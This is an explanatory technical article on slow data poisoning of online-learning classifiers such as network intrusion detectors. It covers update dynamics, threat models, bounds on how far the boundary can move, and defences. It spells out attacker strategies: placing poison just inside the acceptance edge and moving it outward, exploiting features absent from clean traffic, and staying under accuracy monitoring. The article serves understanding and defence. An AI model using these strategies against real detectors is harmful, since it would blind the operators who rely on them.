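# Slow Poisoning of Online-Learning Classifiers: How Small Injections in Each Round Shift the Decision Boundary

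## What does it mean to poison a model that keeps learning?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or network connections into attacks and normal traffic. Most classifiers today are built with machine learning. Engineers give a training algorithm many examples with the right answers, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model's answers match. In a data poisoning attack, someone who can get samples into the training data chooses them so that the trained model behaves differently.

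Wang and Chaudhuri noted in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) that early research on poisoning mostly assumed that training happens once. But many classifiers in use learn online, meaning that their operators keep training them on new data after deployment. Each update gives an attacker another chance to add samples to the training data. A slow poisoning attack adds a few chosen samples per update over many updates.

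### One round of an intrusion detector

Suppose a company runs a network intrusion detector, a classifier that raises an alert on connections that look like attacks, and retrains it every weekend. Each cycle of collecting data and updating the model is one round.

Sensors record each of the week's connections as a row of numbers, called features, that give its duration, the bytes it sent out and the number of ports it touched. Analysts cannot inspect millions of connections, so the company labels them using the current detector's output. Connections that the detector classified as normal join the training data as "normal", alongside older attacks and normal traffic that analysts labelled by hand. The training algorithm then updates the weights. The new version goes live on Monday, and its classifications determine what enters the next round's training data.

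Published designs follow a similar loop. *AOC-IDS* (2024) describes a detector that starts from a small hand-labelled set, adds new traffic labelled with its own predictions, and updates on the combined data after every *m* new entries. The detector in *Online Self-Supervised Deep Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) also selects its own training packets, but it must meet a trust criterion before each update.

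To see what an update changes, picture each connection as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The decision boundary is the surface in that space at which the classifier's answer switches from one class to the other. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the answer depends on the sign of $w^{\top}x$, so the boundary is the set of points where $w^{\top}x = 0$. Wang and Chaudhuri study a learner that updates after every single sample by online gradient descent:

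$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\left(\nabla \ell(w_t,(x_t,y_t)) + \nabla\Omega(w_t)\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how badly the current weights fit the sample $x_t$ with label $y_t$. The gradient $\nabla\ell$ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the algorithm steps the other way. The learning rate $\eta_t$ scales the step, and $\Omega$ is a regulariser, a penalty that usually keeps the weights small.

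A made-up example with one feature shows the size of the effect. Let $x$ be the share of a connection's traffic that leaves the company, and let the detector raise an alert when the score $10x - 5$ is positive, so the boundary is at $x = 0.5$. An attacker sends a connection with $x = 0.49$. It scores −0.1, so it passes and enters the training data as normal. One gradient step on the logistic loss, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no regulariser, changes the score to about $9.977x - 5.048$ and moves the boundary to 0.506. A connection at 0.503 would have raised an alert before the update and no longer does. The attacker can cause this shift with a correctly classified sample close to the boundary, without any wrong labels. Ordinary normal traffic pushes the boundary in the same direction, and the known attacks in the training data push it back.

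Operators can update a model by retraining it from scratch on a window of recent data or by fine-tuning its existing weights, a distinction that *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) draws. A fine-tuned model starts each round with the boundary left by the last round, including any shift caused by poisoning, while a model trained from scratch inherits old poison only through samples still in the window or labels that an earlier, already biased version supplied. Fine-tuning also tends to overwrite what the model learned earlier. One common remedy, which *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) lists in its review of the field, is a replay buffer, a store of earlier samples that the operator mixes into later updates.

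### Why operators update at all

An operator could prevent this kind of poisoning by freezing the model after the first training, but a frozen model can't adapt to concept drift, a genuine change over time in the data or in the relation between inputs and labels. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, separate real drift, which changes the probability of a label given the input, from virtual drift, which changes only how often different inputs occur. If the company installs new backup software and large nightly transfers become common, that is virtual drift. If intruders take over a remote-access tool that only the company's technicians used to use, the same kind of connection is now more likely to be malicious, which is real drift. Even changes in harmless traffic often cause a sharp rise in false alarms,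 according to *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026).

A detector that stops learning can fail within days. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a model trained on 150,000 network flows from Monday to Thursday. With all its parameters fixed, the model processed Friday's 703,000 flows in order and caught between 8% and 18% of the attacks, depending on the features it used. Two of the three feature sets still ranked attacks above normal traffic fairly well (an AUC of about 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but most attacks scored below the alert thresholds set on the earlier days. One benchmark week is thin evidence about networks in general, but it shows how attacks can get through when the threshold is in the wrong place, which is also the result a poisoner wants.

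Other evidence also favors updating. For malware classifiers, *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found that periodic retraining worked much better on average than a static model. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) replayed real traffic in its original order 13 times and found no case in which always updating did worse than never adapting, although updates did cause harm in some of its artificial set-ups. Retraining does not solve the problem of drift, however. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors of the domain names that malware generates automatically, and found that a model trained on fairly recent data degraded badly within a year or two. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) also argues that frequent retraining takes a lot of computation and can fit the model to unstable features for a negligible gain.

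So there are reasons to update a model less often, but hardly any to stop updating it. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) explains that drift in security is permanent and partly adversarial, because attackers change their methods in response to defenders tracking them. The detector therefore has to learn from new attacker behaviour, and an operator who discarded all data that an attacker had influenced would lose the samples that the next version most needs.

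### Poisoning, evasion and the attacker's aim

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks on classifiers partly by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning happens during training. Evasion happens afterwards, when the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters an input until the model misclassifies it. An attacker who uses evasion to smuggle data past the detector must disguise each transfer, but one who has already moved the boundary by poisoning can send the data undisguised. In online learning the two kinds of attack overlap in practice, because an input that the detector classifies today may be a training sample tomorrow.

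Attackers also differ in what they want. An availability attack degrades the model overall until its owner can no longer use it. NIST's example is a 2008 attack on spam filters. The attackers added long runs of words from legitimate mail to spam messages, so the filters learned to associate those words with spam and began to block real mail. An integrity attack causes specific errors that serve the attacker. For example, a backdoor attack makes the model misclassify any input that contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. An attacker who gradually shifts the intrusion detector until it accepts one kind of data transfer as normal is also carrying out an integrity attack.

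The attacker's aim affects the chance of discovery. An availability attack degrades performance generally, so operators can usually detect it by monitoring accuracy, though perhaps only after the damage is done. Targeted poisoning can be harder to notice, because a detector that errs only on one narrow kind of traffic can still have excellent average accuracy. NIST calls this kind of poisoning notoriously hard to defend against.

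### What the attacker controls and knows

Any claim about a poisoning attack depends on what researchers assume the attacker can do. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that change only labels, attacks that change only inputs, and attacks that change both or fabricate whole samples. Changing only inputs, known as clean-label poisoning, is often the realistic kind. In malware detection, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software or some other outside process assigns the label. Similarly, an attacker targeting the company's detector can shape the features of his own connections, within the limits of what a working connection looks like, but the current model labels them, so he has to choose features that will get the label he wants.

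The number of poisoned samples also matters, and papers count it differently. Some give the poison share, the fraction of a round's training samples that the attacker controls. Wang and Chaudhuri instead allow changes to at most $K$ samples in the whole stream, and they limit every feature to the range from −1 to 1 so that a single enormous outlier cannot distort the model. Their attacker replaces clean samples, whereas someone who sends extra traffic to a network only adds samples, so all the clean ones remain to counteract the poison.

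The attacker can also choose when to attack, which has little meaning when training happens once on a fixed set. In a stream, a changed sample affects the weights at the next step and, through them, all later weights, so its position can matter as much as its content. An attacker who can change 10 samples in a stream of 1,000 has about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets of positions to choose from.

How well an attacker can use these powers depends on what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's design and the training settings. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker also knows the entire stream in order, including clean samples that have yet to arrive, which hardly anyone could know outside a laboratory. Researchers usually defend this assumption by saying that it shows the worst case and that defenders shouldn't rely on secrecy, since attackers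 can often reconstruct a model's parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall anywhere between the two. They might know the model's design but not its weights, or have data similar to the training data. These labels are loose, and two papers may describe attackers with quite different powers as "black-box". With an intrusion detector, even the outputs may be hard to see, because alerts go to the defender.

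The set-up also includes when the damage counts. In the semi-online setting, only the model at the end of the stream matters, and the attacker maximises $f(w_T)$, where $f$ is some measure of harm, such as the error rate, and $T$ is the length of the stream. In the fully online setting, every intermediate model is in use, and the attacker maximises the sum $\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w_t)$. A thief who needs the detector to miss one large transfer on a known night has a semi-online aim, even though the detector is in use all year. If he takes out a little every week instead, his aim is fully online, and an attack that works only in the last round is of almost no use to him. Wang and Chaudhuri designed attacks for both settings. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) defines the semi-online aim differently, with an attacker who tries to steer the learner to within a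 set tolerance of a particular target model. That fits slow poisoning well, since the attacker usually wants the boundary in a certain place and has no interest in errors elsewhere.

### Single samples or a whole false pattern

Korycki and Krawczyk divide poisoning of data streams into two types. In instance-level poisoning (they call it instance-based), the attacker injects individual corrupted samples, with flipped labels or altered features. In concept-level poisoning, the injected samples form a coherent false pattern, clustered as real data would be, so that the stream seems to have changed. They argue that filters for noise and outliers may catch the first type at low rates but miss the second, and that the second requires the attacker to know much more about the real data. They also argue that single samples can hamper adaptation to a real change but do not set off false alarms in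 drift detectors, the monitors that signal when a stream has changed, whereas a false concept can do both. Korycki and Krawczyk went on to build a drift detector meant to withstand such attacks. Later security work adopted the division; *Learn to Adapt* (2022), for example, tests both kinds of injection.

Recent experiments partly support the claim about alarms. *Online AutoML* (2026) poisoned online classifiers for networks of connected devices and checked whether a standard drift detector's alarms coincided with poisoned samples. None did when the labels were flipped. When noise was injected into the features at a poisoning rate of 0.4, one of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned sample for an undefended model, and one of two for a model hardened by adversarial training. The test is narrow because an alarm can come some time after the samples that caused it, and counting only exact coincidences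 would miss that.

Slow poisoning falls between these types. Within one round it consists of scattered individual samples, but over many rounds the samples all push the classifier in the same direction. Together they can look like what Korycki and Krawczyk call incremental drift, in which one distribution passes into another through a series of intermediate mixtures. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which NIST published in February 2007, describes the same danger in network security. It compares static profiles of normal activity, which go out of date, with dynamic profiles, which adjust constantly. An attacker can start with small amounts of malicious activity and slowly increase them, and if the increase is slow enough, the system may add that activity to its profile of normal behavior.

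A slow attack takes longer, but the change in each round is less visible. Suppose the company trains on 100,000 samples a week and the attacker has 20,000 poisoned ones. If the attacker injects them all at once, they make up a fifth of that week's data, which even a crude check might catch. Spreading them over twenty weeks reduces their share to 1% of each week's data. But the attack then takes nearly five months, and the clean samples can push the boundary back every week.

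## Why do small disturbances add up over the rounds?

How far a slow attack gets depends on how much of one round's shift is left when the next round's samples arrive. In gradient descent, every update starts from the weights that the previous update produced:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

This is the rule from the intrusion detector above, with the gradients of the loss and the regulariser combined into one term $g_t$ and averaged over the samples in round $t$. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, write such learners in the general form $\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, z_t)$, where the next model depends only on the current model $\theta_t$ and the incoming data $z_t$. Older samples can therefore affect the next model only through the current weights.

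### The displacement as a sum of old pushes

Suppose for now that each round consists of a single update. Let $w^*$ be the weights at which the model would settle on clean data alone, and let $d_t = w_t - w^*$ be the displacement in round $t$. At $w^*$ the gradients of the clean samples cancel out on average. Away from $w^*$ they no longer cancel, and for small displacements their average grows in proportion to the distance. The factor of proportionality is the curvature $h$ of the clean loss, which measures how quickly the slope increases on the way out from the minimum. If the attacker has a share $p$ of the samples, and these have an average gradient $q_t$, then

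$$d_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)\,d_t - \eta p\, q_t$$

where $h$ already allows for the clean samples making up only part of the data. Starting from no displacement, the first round gives $d_1 = -\eta p\,q_0$ and the second gives $d_2 = -\eta p\,[(1-\eta h)\,q_0 + q_1]$. After $T$ rounds,

$$d_T = -\eta p \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} (1-\eta h)^{T-1-k}\, q_k$$

The displacement is therefore the sum of all past poison gradients, each multiplied by $1-\eta h$ once for every later update.

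That factor is the share of a displacement that survives one update. If the learning rate times the curvature is 0.1, 90% of the displacement remains after one update, 35% after ten and almost nothing after a hundred. If the product is only 0.001, about 90% remains after a hundred updates. With no curvature, the factor is 1 and the whole displacement remains indefinitely.

A real model has many weights, and the curvature differs from one direction in weight space to another. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, worked out what this means for a gradient that stays the same over $K$ updates. Its total effect is proportional to

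$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K h}}{h}$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, this comes to about 1 after 100 updates in a direction with curvature 1, and to 10 in a flat direction. After 1,000 updates, it is still about 1 in the curved direction but has grown to 100 in the flat one.

The same formula applies when each round contains many updates. After $K$ updates, about $e^{-\eta K h}$ of an old displacement remains. If a weekly fine-tuning run makes 1,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.001, a displacement in a direction with curvature 1 shrinks by nearly two thirds every week. With a curvature of 0.01, it shrinks by about 1% a week, and 82% of it remains after twenty weeks.

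Bae and colleagues studied how a trained network would differ if certain samples had been missing from its training data. Poisoning is the reverse case, in which samples are added. In networks with between 560,000 and 120 million parameters, their approximation predicted the effect of retraining without groups of samples better than existing methods did. Good predictions required an accurate estimate of the curvature, which an earlier method had set to zero, so the shrinking factor matters in real networks too.

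The formula is still an approximation for small displacements. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) proved that its error need not grow with the number of updates, but the proof assumes small learning rates that fall during training. An operator who wants a detector to keep adapting cannot let the learning rate fall towards zero. For an attack that lasts hundreds of rounds, the sum explains the mechanism but may not predict the final position well.

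*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) tracked the weights of a small vision network and of a language model trained on Shakespeare during ordinary training. In strongly curved directions, the weights stayed near the minimum and their variance soon levelled off, but the variance kept growing in directions with curvature near zero or slightly below it. Where the curvature is negative, the factor $1-\eta h$ is greater than 1, so an old push grows by itself until the approximation breaks down. These experiments had no attacker, but poison gradients pass through the same updates.

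### Directed pushes and random ones

Every batch of clean data also disturbs the weights a little, because no batch represents the whole stream exactly. These disturbances add up much more slowly than poison does because their directions vary. *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the standard calculation for a random walk, in which each update moves a weight by an independent random amount. The variances add, so after $T$ steps of typical size $s$ the variance is $Ts^2$ and the typical distance from the start is $s\sqrt{T}$. An attacker who moves the weight by $u$ in the same direction at every step moves it a total of $uT$.

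An attack can be invisible in one round and large after a hundred because the attacker's pushes add up in one direction, while random disturbances partly cancel. Suppose that in each round the attacker moves the weights by 1 unit and a random disturbance moves them by 2, and that nothing pulls them back. After four rounds, each has typically moved the weights about 4 units. After 100 rounds, the attacker has moved them 100 units and the random disturbances typically 20. In trained networks the random part may be even smaller. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reviews conflicting measurements from 2017. Some found growth with the square root of time, as in ordinary diffusion, and others found much slower, logarithmic growth.

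If the clean data do pull the boundary back, the effects of steady and random disturbances both level off. With a factor of 0.905, a steady push builds up to about 10.5 times its size in one round, while random disturbances of the same size build up to only about 2.4 times.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, studied this problem in distributed training, where many machines compute gradients and a server combines them. Malicious machines can send gradients that differ from the honest ones by less than the honest ones differ from each other. The server cannot identify them in any single round, even if it combines the gradients with a median or another outlier-resistant rule. For any rule that ignores which machine sent what in earlier rounds, they proved that an error remains however long training continues. In the worst case it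 is at least of the order of $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\delta$ is the malicious share of machines, $\sigma^2$ the variance of honest gradients and $\mu$ a lower limit on the curvature. The error grows with noise because larger manipulations go undetected, and it grows as curvature falls because later training corrects less of the shift. An attacker who sends traffic past an intrusion detector has less control over the gradients, since he can influence them only through actual samples, but the argument about noise still applies.

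### How old poison reaches the next model

So far, only the weights have carried the effects of earlier rounds forward, as happens when an operator fine-tunes the model. Stored data and the labels the model gives to new data also carry these effects forward, even if the operator retrains from scratch.

The attacker can use the weights to proceed by trial and correction. Zhang and colleagues treat the current model as the state of a system that the attacker steers. He sees the effect of earlier poison and chooses the next sample accordingly, so he doesn't need to know at the start where the boundary will be in round 50.

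A detector that trains on **stored data** can learn from the same poisoned sample many times. Suppose a company retrains its detector from scratch every weekend on the last eight weeks of traffic. Each poisoned connection is then used in eight training runs. If the attacker contributes 1% of the traffic each week, the poisoned share of the whole window rises to 1% over eight weeks and then stays there. With reliable labels, the decision boundary should stop shifting further at about that point too. A replay buffer has no time limit unless the operator sets one, so a poisoned sample in it may be used in updates for years.

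**The labels** can spread the bias to data that the attacker never touched. Once the boundary has moved, connections from unrelated intruders may also enter the next training set as "normal". These wrong labels on otherwise clean data move $w^*$ itself, so the clean samples still pull the model back, but toward a $w^*$ that has already shifted.

### A worked example

The following numerical example illustrates the effect of the pull. The detector is invented, and the figures are an original calculation, not results from a published experiment.

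The detector keeps one number $m$, the centre of the "normal" class, which starts at 0. It accepts every input below $m+3$ as normal and raises an alert for the rest. Attacks follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, so at the start the detector misses 2.3% of them. In each round, the detector moves $m$ by a tenth of the distance to the average of the samples it trains on. The attacker controls 5% of these samples and places them all just below $m+3$, because samples further out would raise an alert and not enter the training data as normal, and samples further in would shift the average less.

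Suppose first that the clean samples are centred on 0. Then

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + 0.1\,[\,0.05 \cdot 3 + 0.95\,(0-m_t)\,] = 0.905\,m_t + 0.015$$

The injected samples move $m$ by 0.015 in the first round. But the further $m$ moves, the more strongly the clean samples pull it back, and the two effects balance at $m \approx 0.16$. The attack covers 90% of that distance in 23 rounds, and continuing it moves $m$ very little further. The detector then misses about 3.3% of attacks.

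If the learning rule were changed so that clean samples had no effect on $m$ but the poison had the same effect as before, the centre would increase by 0.015 every round indefinitely.

| Rounds | Centre $m$, with pull | Missed attacks | Centre $m$, no pull | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 0 | 2.3% |
| 50 | 0.16 | 3.3% | 0.75 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 3.3% | 1.50 | 31% |
| 200 | 0.16 | 3.3% | 3.00 | 84% |

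The poison share, the update rate and the position of the poison relative to the edge are the same in both cases, so these three numbers alone are not enough to predict whether the attack will do minor or severe damage.

The update rate does not affect the balance point. At a rate of 0.05, each push and each correction would be half as large, so $m$ would still stop near 0.16, but later. Without the pull, halving the rate only doubles the time the attacker needs. Slower learning therefore protects well against a short burst of poison but much less against a patient attacker.

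The attacker also gains from moving his inputs outward with the edge. After 100 rounds without pull, he is sending inputs at 4.5, which the original detector would have flagged. If he had sent $x=3$ every time, each round would have moved the centre less as it got closer to his samples. The detector would then have missed 21% of attacks after 100 rounds and 46% after 200.

*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) derives the same sort of balance for an attacker who changes labels. One model, the teacher, supplies the correct labels, and the attacker alters them to steer the learner towards another model, the target. Larger alterations carry a larger penalty, scaled by a constant $C$. For a linear learner with very large batches, the weights settle at a fraction $1/(C+1)$ of the way from teacher to target. If the attacker can alter only a share $\rho$ of each batch,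 the fraction falls to about $1/(C/\rho+1)$. At $C=1$, the weights would move halfway to the target if the attacker could alter every label, but only about 4.8% of the way if the attacker could alter 5% of them. The invented detector likewise stopped about 5% of the way to the poison's initial position.

Small batches helped the attacker in this analysis because he could fit his changes to the few samples in each one. With batches of 20 and one altered label in each, the formula gives 13% instead of 4.8%. To do this, he needs to see the learner's weights, which few real attackers could. Experiments with real images, in which the attacker could alter all the labels, showed a similar relation between attack effort and final displacement. These results support the idea of a balance point, but the clean data in the analysis always pulled back at full strength.

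### When clean data stop pulling back

A detector based on a running average responds to every clean sample, so it would never lose their pull completely. Many classifiers, however, respond less to samples they already classify well. Classifiers trained with the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-ys)$, are a common example. Here $s$ is the score and $y$ is +1 or −1 depending on the correct class. A sample whose score is on the correct side by at least 1 has zero loss and zero gradient, so if all the clean samples meet this margin, they contribute nothing to the update. A poisoned sample just inside the acceptance edge is also on the correct side, but by less than 1, so it still moves the boundary.

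With the logistic loss, the gradients from clean data become very small but never reach zero. In the earlier detector with the score $10x-5$, the attacker's connection at $x=0.49$ pushes on the constant term of the score with a strength of 0.475. A known attack at $x=1$, with a score of 5, pushes back with a strength of only 0.0067, so it takes about 70 such attacks to offset one poisoned connection. The known attacks push back harder as the boundary approaches them. If the boundary moves to 0.8 and the slope stays the same, the attack at $x=1$ pushes back about 18 times as hard as before, but by then a new kind of data theft at $x=0.7$ would pass as normal. The wider the gap between the two classes in the training data, the further an attacker can move the boundary before the clean data pushes back strongly.

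Poisoned samples also keep more of their influence in regions with few clean samples. Wang and colleagues showed that a later sample reduces an earlier one's influence to the extent that their gradients are similar. In their example, a text about quantum computing used early in a language model's training keeps most of its influence if few similar texts follow, but hardly matters in the end if many do. An attacker could therefore choose a kind of traffic that the company's clean data rarely contain.

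A linear classifier shows the extreme case. Suppose one feature records whether a connection uses an old protocol that nobody on the company's network uses, so the feature is 0 in every clean sample. The gradient for its weight is proportional to the feature's value, so clean samples never change that weight, whatever loss the model uses. The attacker sends connections that use the protocol but otherwise look harmless, and each one moves the weight towards "normal". Clean data could correct the weight only if someone on the network started using the protocol.

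There is some evidence that flat directions matter less than this suggests. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, found that a training sample's effect in completely flat directions need not settle down and can depend on the whole course of training. But in their regression task on the strength of concrete, those directions had almost no effect on the network's predictions. They also showed that for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, a sample's effect has no component in these directions. However, both results concern the influence of samples on a loss that already includes them. The attacker wants to change the answer for old-protocol connections, which the clean data don't cover, so an average over ordinary test cases would not reveal much about them.

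A regulariser that penalises large weights pulls the model towards zero in every direction, including the direction of the unused protocol, but the clean data would not necessarily put the boundary there. When Margiotta and colleagues used such a penalty on large image classifiers, even the strongest attacks no longer moved the model all the way to the target, but the model also stayed some distance from the correct solution with almost no attack.

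Defences can also weaken the pull. In *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (2019), Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González proposed rejecting any training sample whose label has a low probability under the current model. In their test on handwritten digits, an attack meant to make a classifier confuse 6 and 9 raised that error from 12% to 25%. Rejecting samples whose label had a probability below 0.1 stopped the attack completely. But the filter relies on the current model. Suppose a slow attack has already moved the company's boundary, and an analyst labels a missed data theft as an attack. If the detector gives that label a probability of 5%, the filter discards a sample that would have helped move the boundary back. Collinge and colleagues warn that a strict threshold makes it harder to adapt to real changes, and they expect the filter to push attackers towards subtler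 and more persistent methods.

### Why accuracy can stay high meanwhile

Operators often watch how well the model does on normal traffic because their analysts complain about false alarms. This kind of poisoning improves performance on normal traffic. Suppose clean normal inputs to the invented detector have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At the start, 0.13% of them exceed the threshold of 3 and raise a false alarm. After 100 rounds without pull, the threshold is 4.5 and the false alarm rate is about 3 in a million.

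Overall accuracy is not much better as a warning when attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are attacks and the detector initially classifies 99.8% of inputs correctly. After 200 rounds, it misses 84% of attacks but still classifies 99.2% of inputs correctly. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy might attribute the 0.6-point drop to a slightly unusual month.

Even tests on balanced data can detect the attack late. In one case analysed by Margiotta and colleagues, the attacker tries to make the learner reverse all its answers. The learner's weights then settle at $(1-2d)$ times the correct weights, where $d$ is the fraction of the distance to the attacker's target that they have moved. At $d=0.4$ the weights have shrunk to a fifth of their correct size, but every answer is still right, because the answer depends only on the sign of a linear score, which shrinking the weights does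 not change. Just past $d=0.5$ the sign flips and every answer is wrong. In their experiments with digits and with photographs of cats and dogs, accuracy also fell abruptly at some attack strength, though less cleanly than in the theory.

An attacker can also deliberately make small disturbances add up. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier for 20,000 updates and then altered the images slightly for another 1,000. They chose the alterations to keep accuracy normal while moving the weights to where a later update would do the most damage. Accuracy was still 82.09% after this phase, but a single further update on a batch of unaltered images reduced it to 27.66%. Without the preparation, even a poisoned batch reduced accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%.

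Pang and colleagues point out that poisoning every sample in this phase would affect only 4.76% of all training samples, but that total includes the long clean phase beforehand. An attacker who controls 5% of each round has far less control than one who knows the model's weights and can alter whole batches for 1,000 updates. The experiment shows that test accuracy can be a poor indicator of where the weights are, but it doesn't show how easily a slow attacker could move them there.

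## How far can a small share of bad samples move the boundary?

Kloft and Laskov (2012) derived an exact formula for the limit on how far bad samples can move the boundary of one simple kind of detector, which learns only what normal traffic looks like. The formula appears in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, a short version of which they published in 2010.

A centroid detector stores the average of its training samples, the centre $c$, and raises an alert on any input further than a radius $r$ from $c$. It discards those inputs and adds the rest to its training data, each of which moves the centre slightly. The radius stays fixed because operators usually set it by hand after looking at the alerts.

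The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular exploit, which lies at a point $A$ outside the sphere. He can add traffic of his own but cannot change or delete anyone else's. Kloft and Laskov also assume that he always knows where the centre is, because someone who can listen to the protected application's traffic can compute roughly the same average.

### The best attack and the detector's memory

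Each accepted sample $x$ moves the centre by a small fraction of $x-c$. As with the invented detector of the previous section, the best place for it is therefore at the edge of what the detector accepts, here in the direction of $A$:

$$x = c + r\,a$$

where $a$ is a vector of length 1 pointing towards $A$. The next sample goes to the same spot on the sphere, which has moved a little by then.

The effect of a sample depends on what the detector remembers. Suppose first that it keeps everything. It starts with $n$ clean samples, so the attacker's $k$-th sample is one of $n+k$ and moves the centre by $r/(n+k)$. After $i$ poisoned samples, the displacement $D_i$, measured in radii, is

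$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

The logarithm is the area under $1/x$ from $n$ to $n+i$, and the sum never exceeds that area. The attacker therefore needs at least $n(e^{D}-1)$ samples to move the centre by $D$ radii, and this minimum grows exponentially with the distance.

Now suppose the detector keeps the number of samples fixed at $n$ by removing a point equal to the current average each time it adds a new sample. Kloft and Laskov call this rule average-out. Each poisoned sample then moves the centre by $r/n$, however many came before it, so $D_i = i/n$. With $n=100$, the two rules compare as follows.

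| Displacement in radii | Poisoned samples needed, all data kept | Poisoned samples needed, window of 100 with average-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 50 |
| 1 | 172 | 100 |
| 2 | 639 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,909 | 300 |
| 5 | 14,742 | 500 |

Keeping all the data makes little difference for small displacements but protects the detector well against large ones. However, it also makes the detector adapt more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the traffic, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

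Other ways of removing old samples do not help much. Removing a random sample has the same effect on average as average-out. Removing the oldest one is worse at first, because each poisoned sample then replaces a clean one from near the original centre. While those clean samples last, the update rule gives $D_{i+1} = D_i + (D_i+1)/n$ on average, so with $n=100$ the attacker needs only about 70 samples to cover one radius. (This figure is a calculation from the update rule, not one that Kloft and Laskov report.)

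Replacing the stored sample most similar to each new one looks harder to exploit, but the displacement still grew linearly in simulations with 100 stored samples. It grew more slowly than under average-out when the data had few dimensions, and faster when they had 100.

### The cap for a limited share

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. In practice, clean traffic arrives too and pulls the centre back. If each new sample is poisoned with probability $\nu$, the average displacement under average-out follows

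$$D_{i+1} = \left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)D_i + \frac{\nu}{n}$$

where $i$ now counts all new samples, clean and poisoned. This is the balance between push and pull from the previous section, applied to a centroid. Its solution is

$$D_i = \left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\right]\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

The term in square brackets rises from 0 towards 1, so the average displacement never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who controls 1% of the samples can move the centre by at most about 0.01 radii on average. The limit is 0.053 radii at 5%, 0.25 at 20%, and a full radius at 50%. The hypothetical detector in the previous section had an acceptance edge 3 units from its centre and a poison share of 5%, so its centre stopped moving after about $3 \times 0.053 \approx 0.16$ units.

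The window length $n$ does not appear in the cap, so a longer window, like a slower update rate, only delays the attacker.

The formula also shows that spreading the poison thinly for stealth makes it less effective against this detector. With a window of 10,000 samples, an attacker who has 1,000 poisoned samples moves the centre by 0.082 radii if they make up a fifth of the traffic until they run out. If they make up only 1% of it, they last twenty times as long but move the centre by just 0.010 radii, about an eighth as far.

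The cap holds only if the average of the clean samples stays the same throughout (no concept drift), the detector accepts every clean sample, and the attacker's share stays constant.

The cap also applies only to the average displacement, and a real detector fluctuates around that average as clean samples come and go. Kloft and Laskov give an upper bound on the variance too. With a window of 100 and a share of 5%, the long-run standard deviation is at most about 0.07 radii, which is more than the cap. With a window of 100,000, it is at most about 0.002. An attacker who needs his exploit to get through only once could wait for a favourable fluctuation, so a long window does offer some protection by limiting the fluctuations.

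### What happens when the detector rejects clean samples

As the sphere moves towards the exploit, some normal traffic on the opposite side falls outside it. The detector raises false alarms on this traffic and stops learning from it. These samples would have pulled the sphere back the hardest, so losing them speeds up the attack.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the share of normal traffic that raises an alert exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the operator discards the current model and reloads a safe one. The cap then becomes

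$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

At a poison share of 5%, a false-alarm limit $\alpha$ of 0.5% raises the cap only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii, and a limit of 1% raises it to 0.063. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the cap grows without bound. The proof also requires normal traffic to be distributed symmetrically along the direction of the attack.

The safeguard works for a sphere because a sphere has a far side, unlike the one-sided detector in the previous section. It also requires someone who can tell false alarms from real ones.

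### A test on web traffic

To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a German research institute and used 2,950 of them as normal traffic. They generated 69 attacks from 20 known exploits. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences in it.

Under the rule that removes the most similar sample, an attacker who supplied all the new data had to replace between 2% and 35% of a 250-request window, depending on the exploit, before the detector accepted it. The displacement grew about half as fast as the average-out formula predicts, partly because an attacker cannot construct a real request for every point in the feature space. The researchers approximated the ideal points by joining pieces of normal requests, and the resulting requests were longer and therefore more conspicuous.

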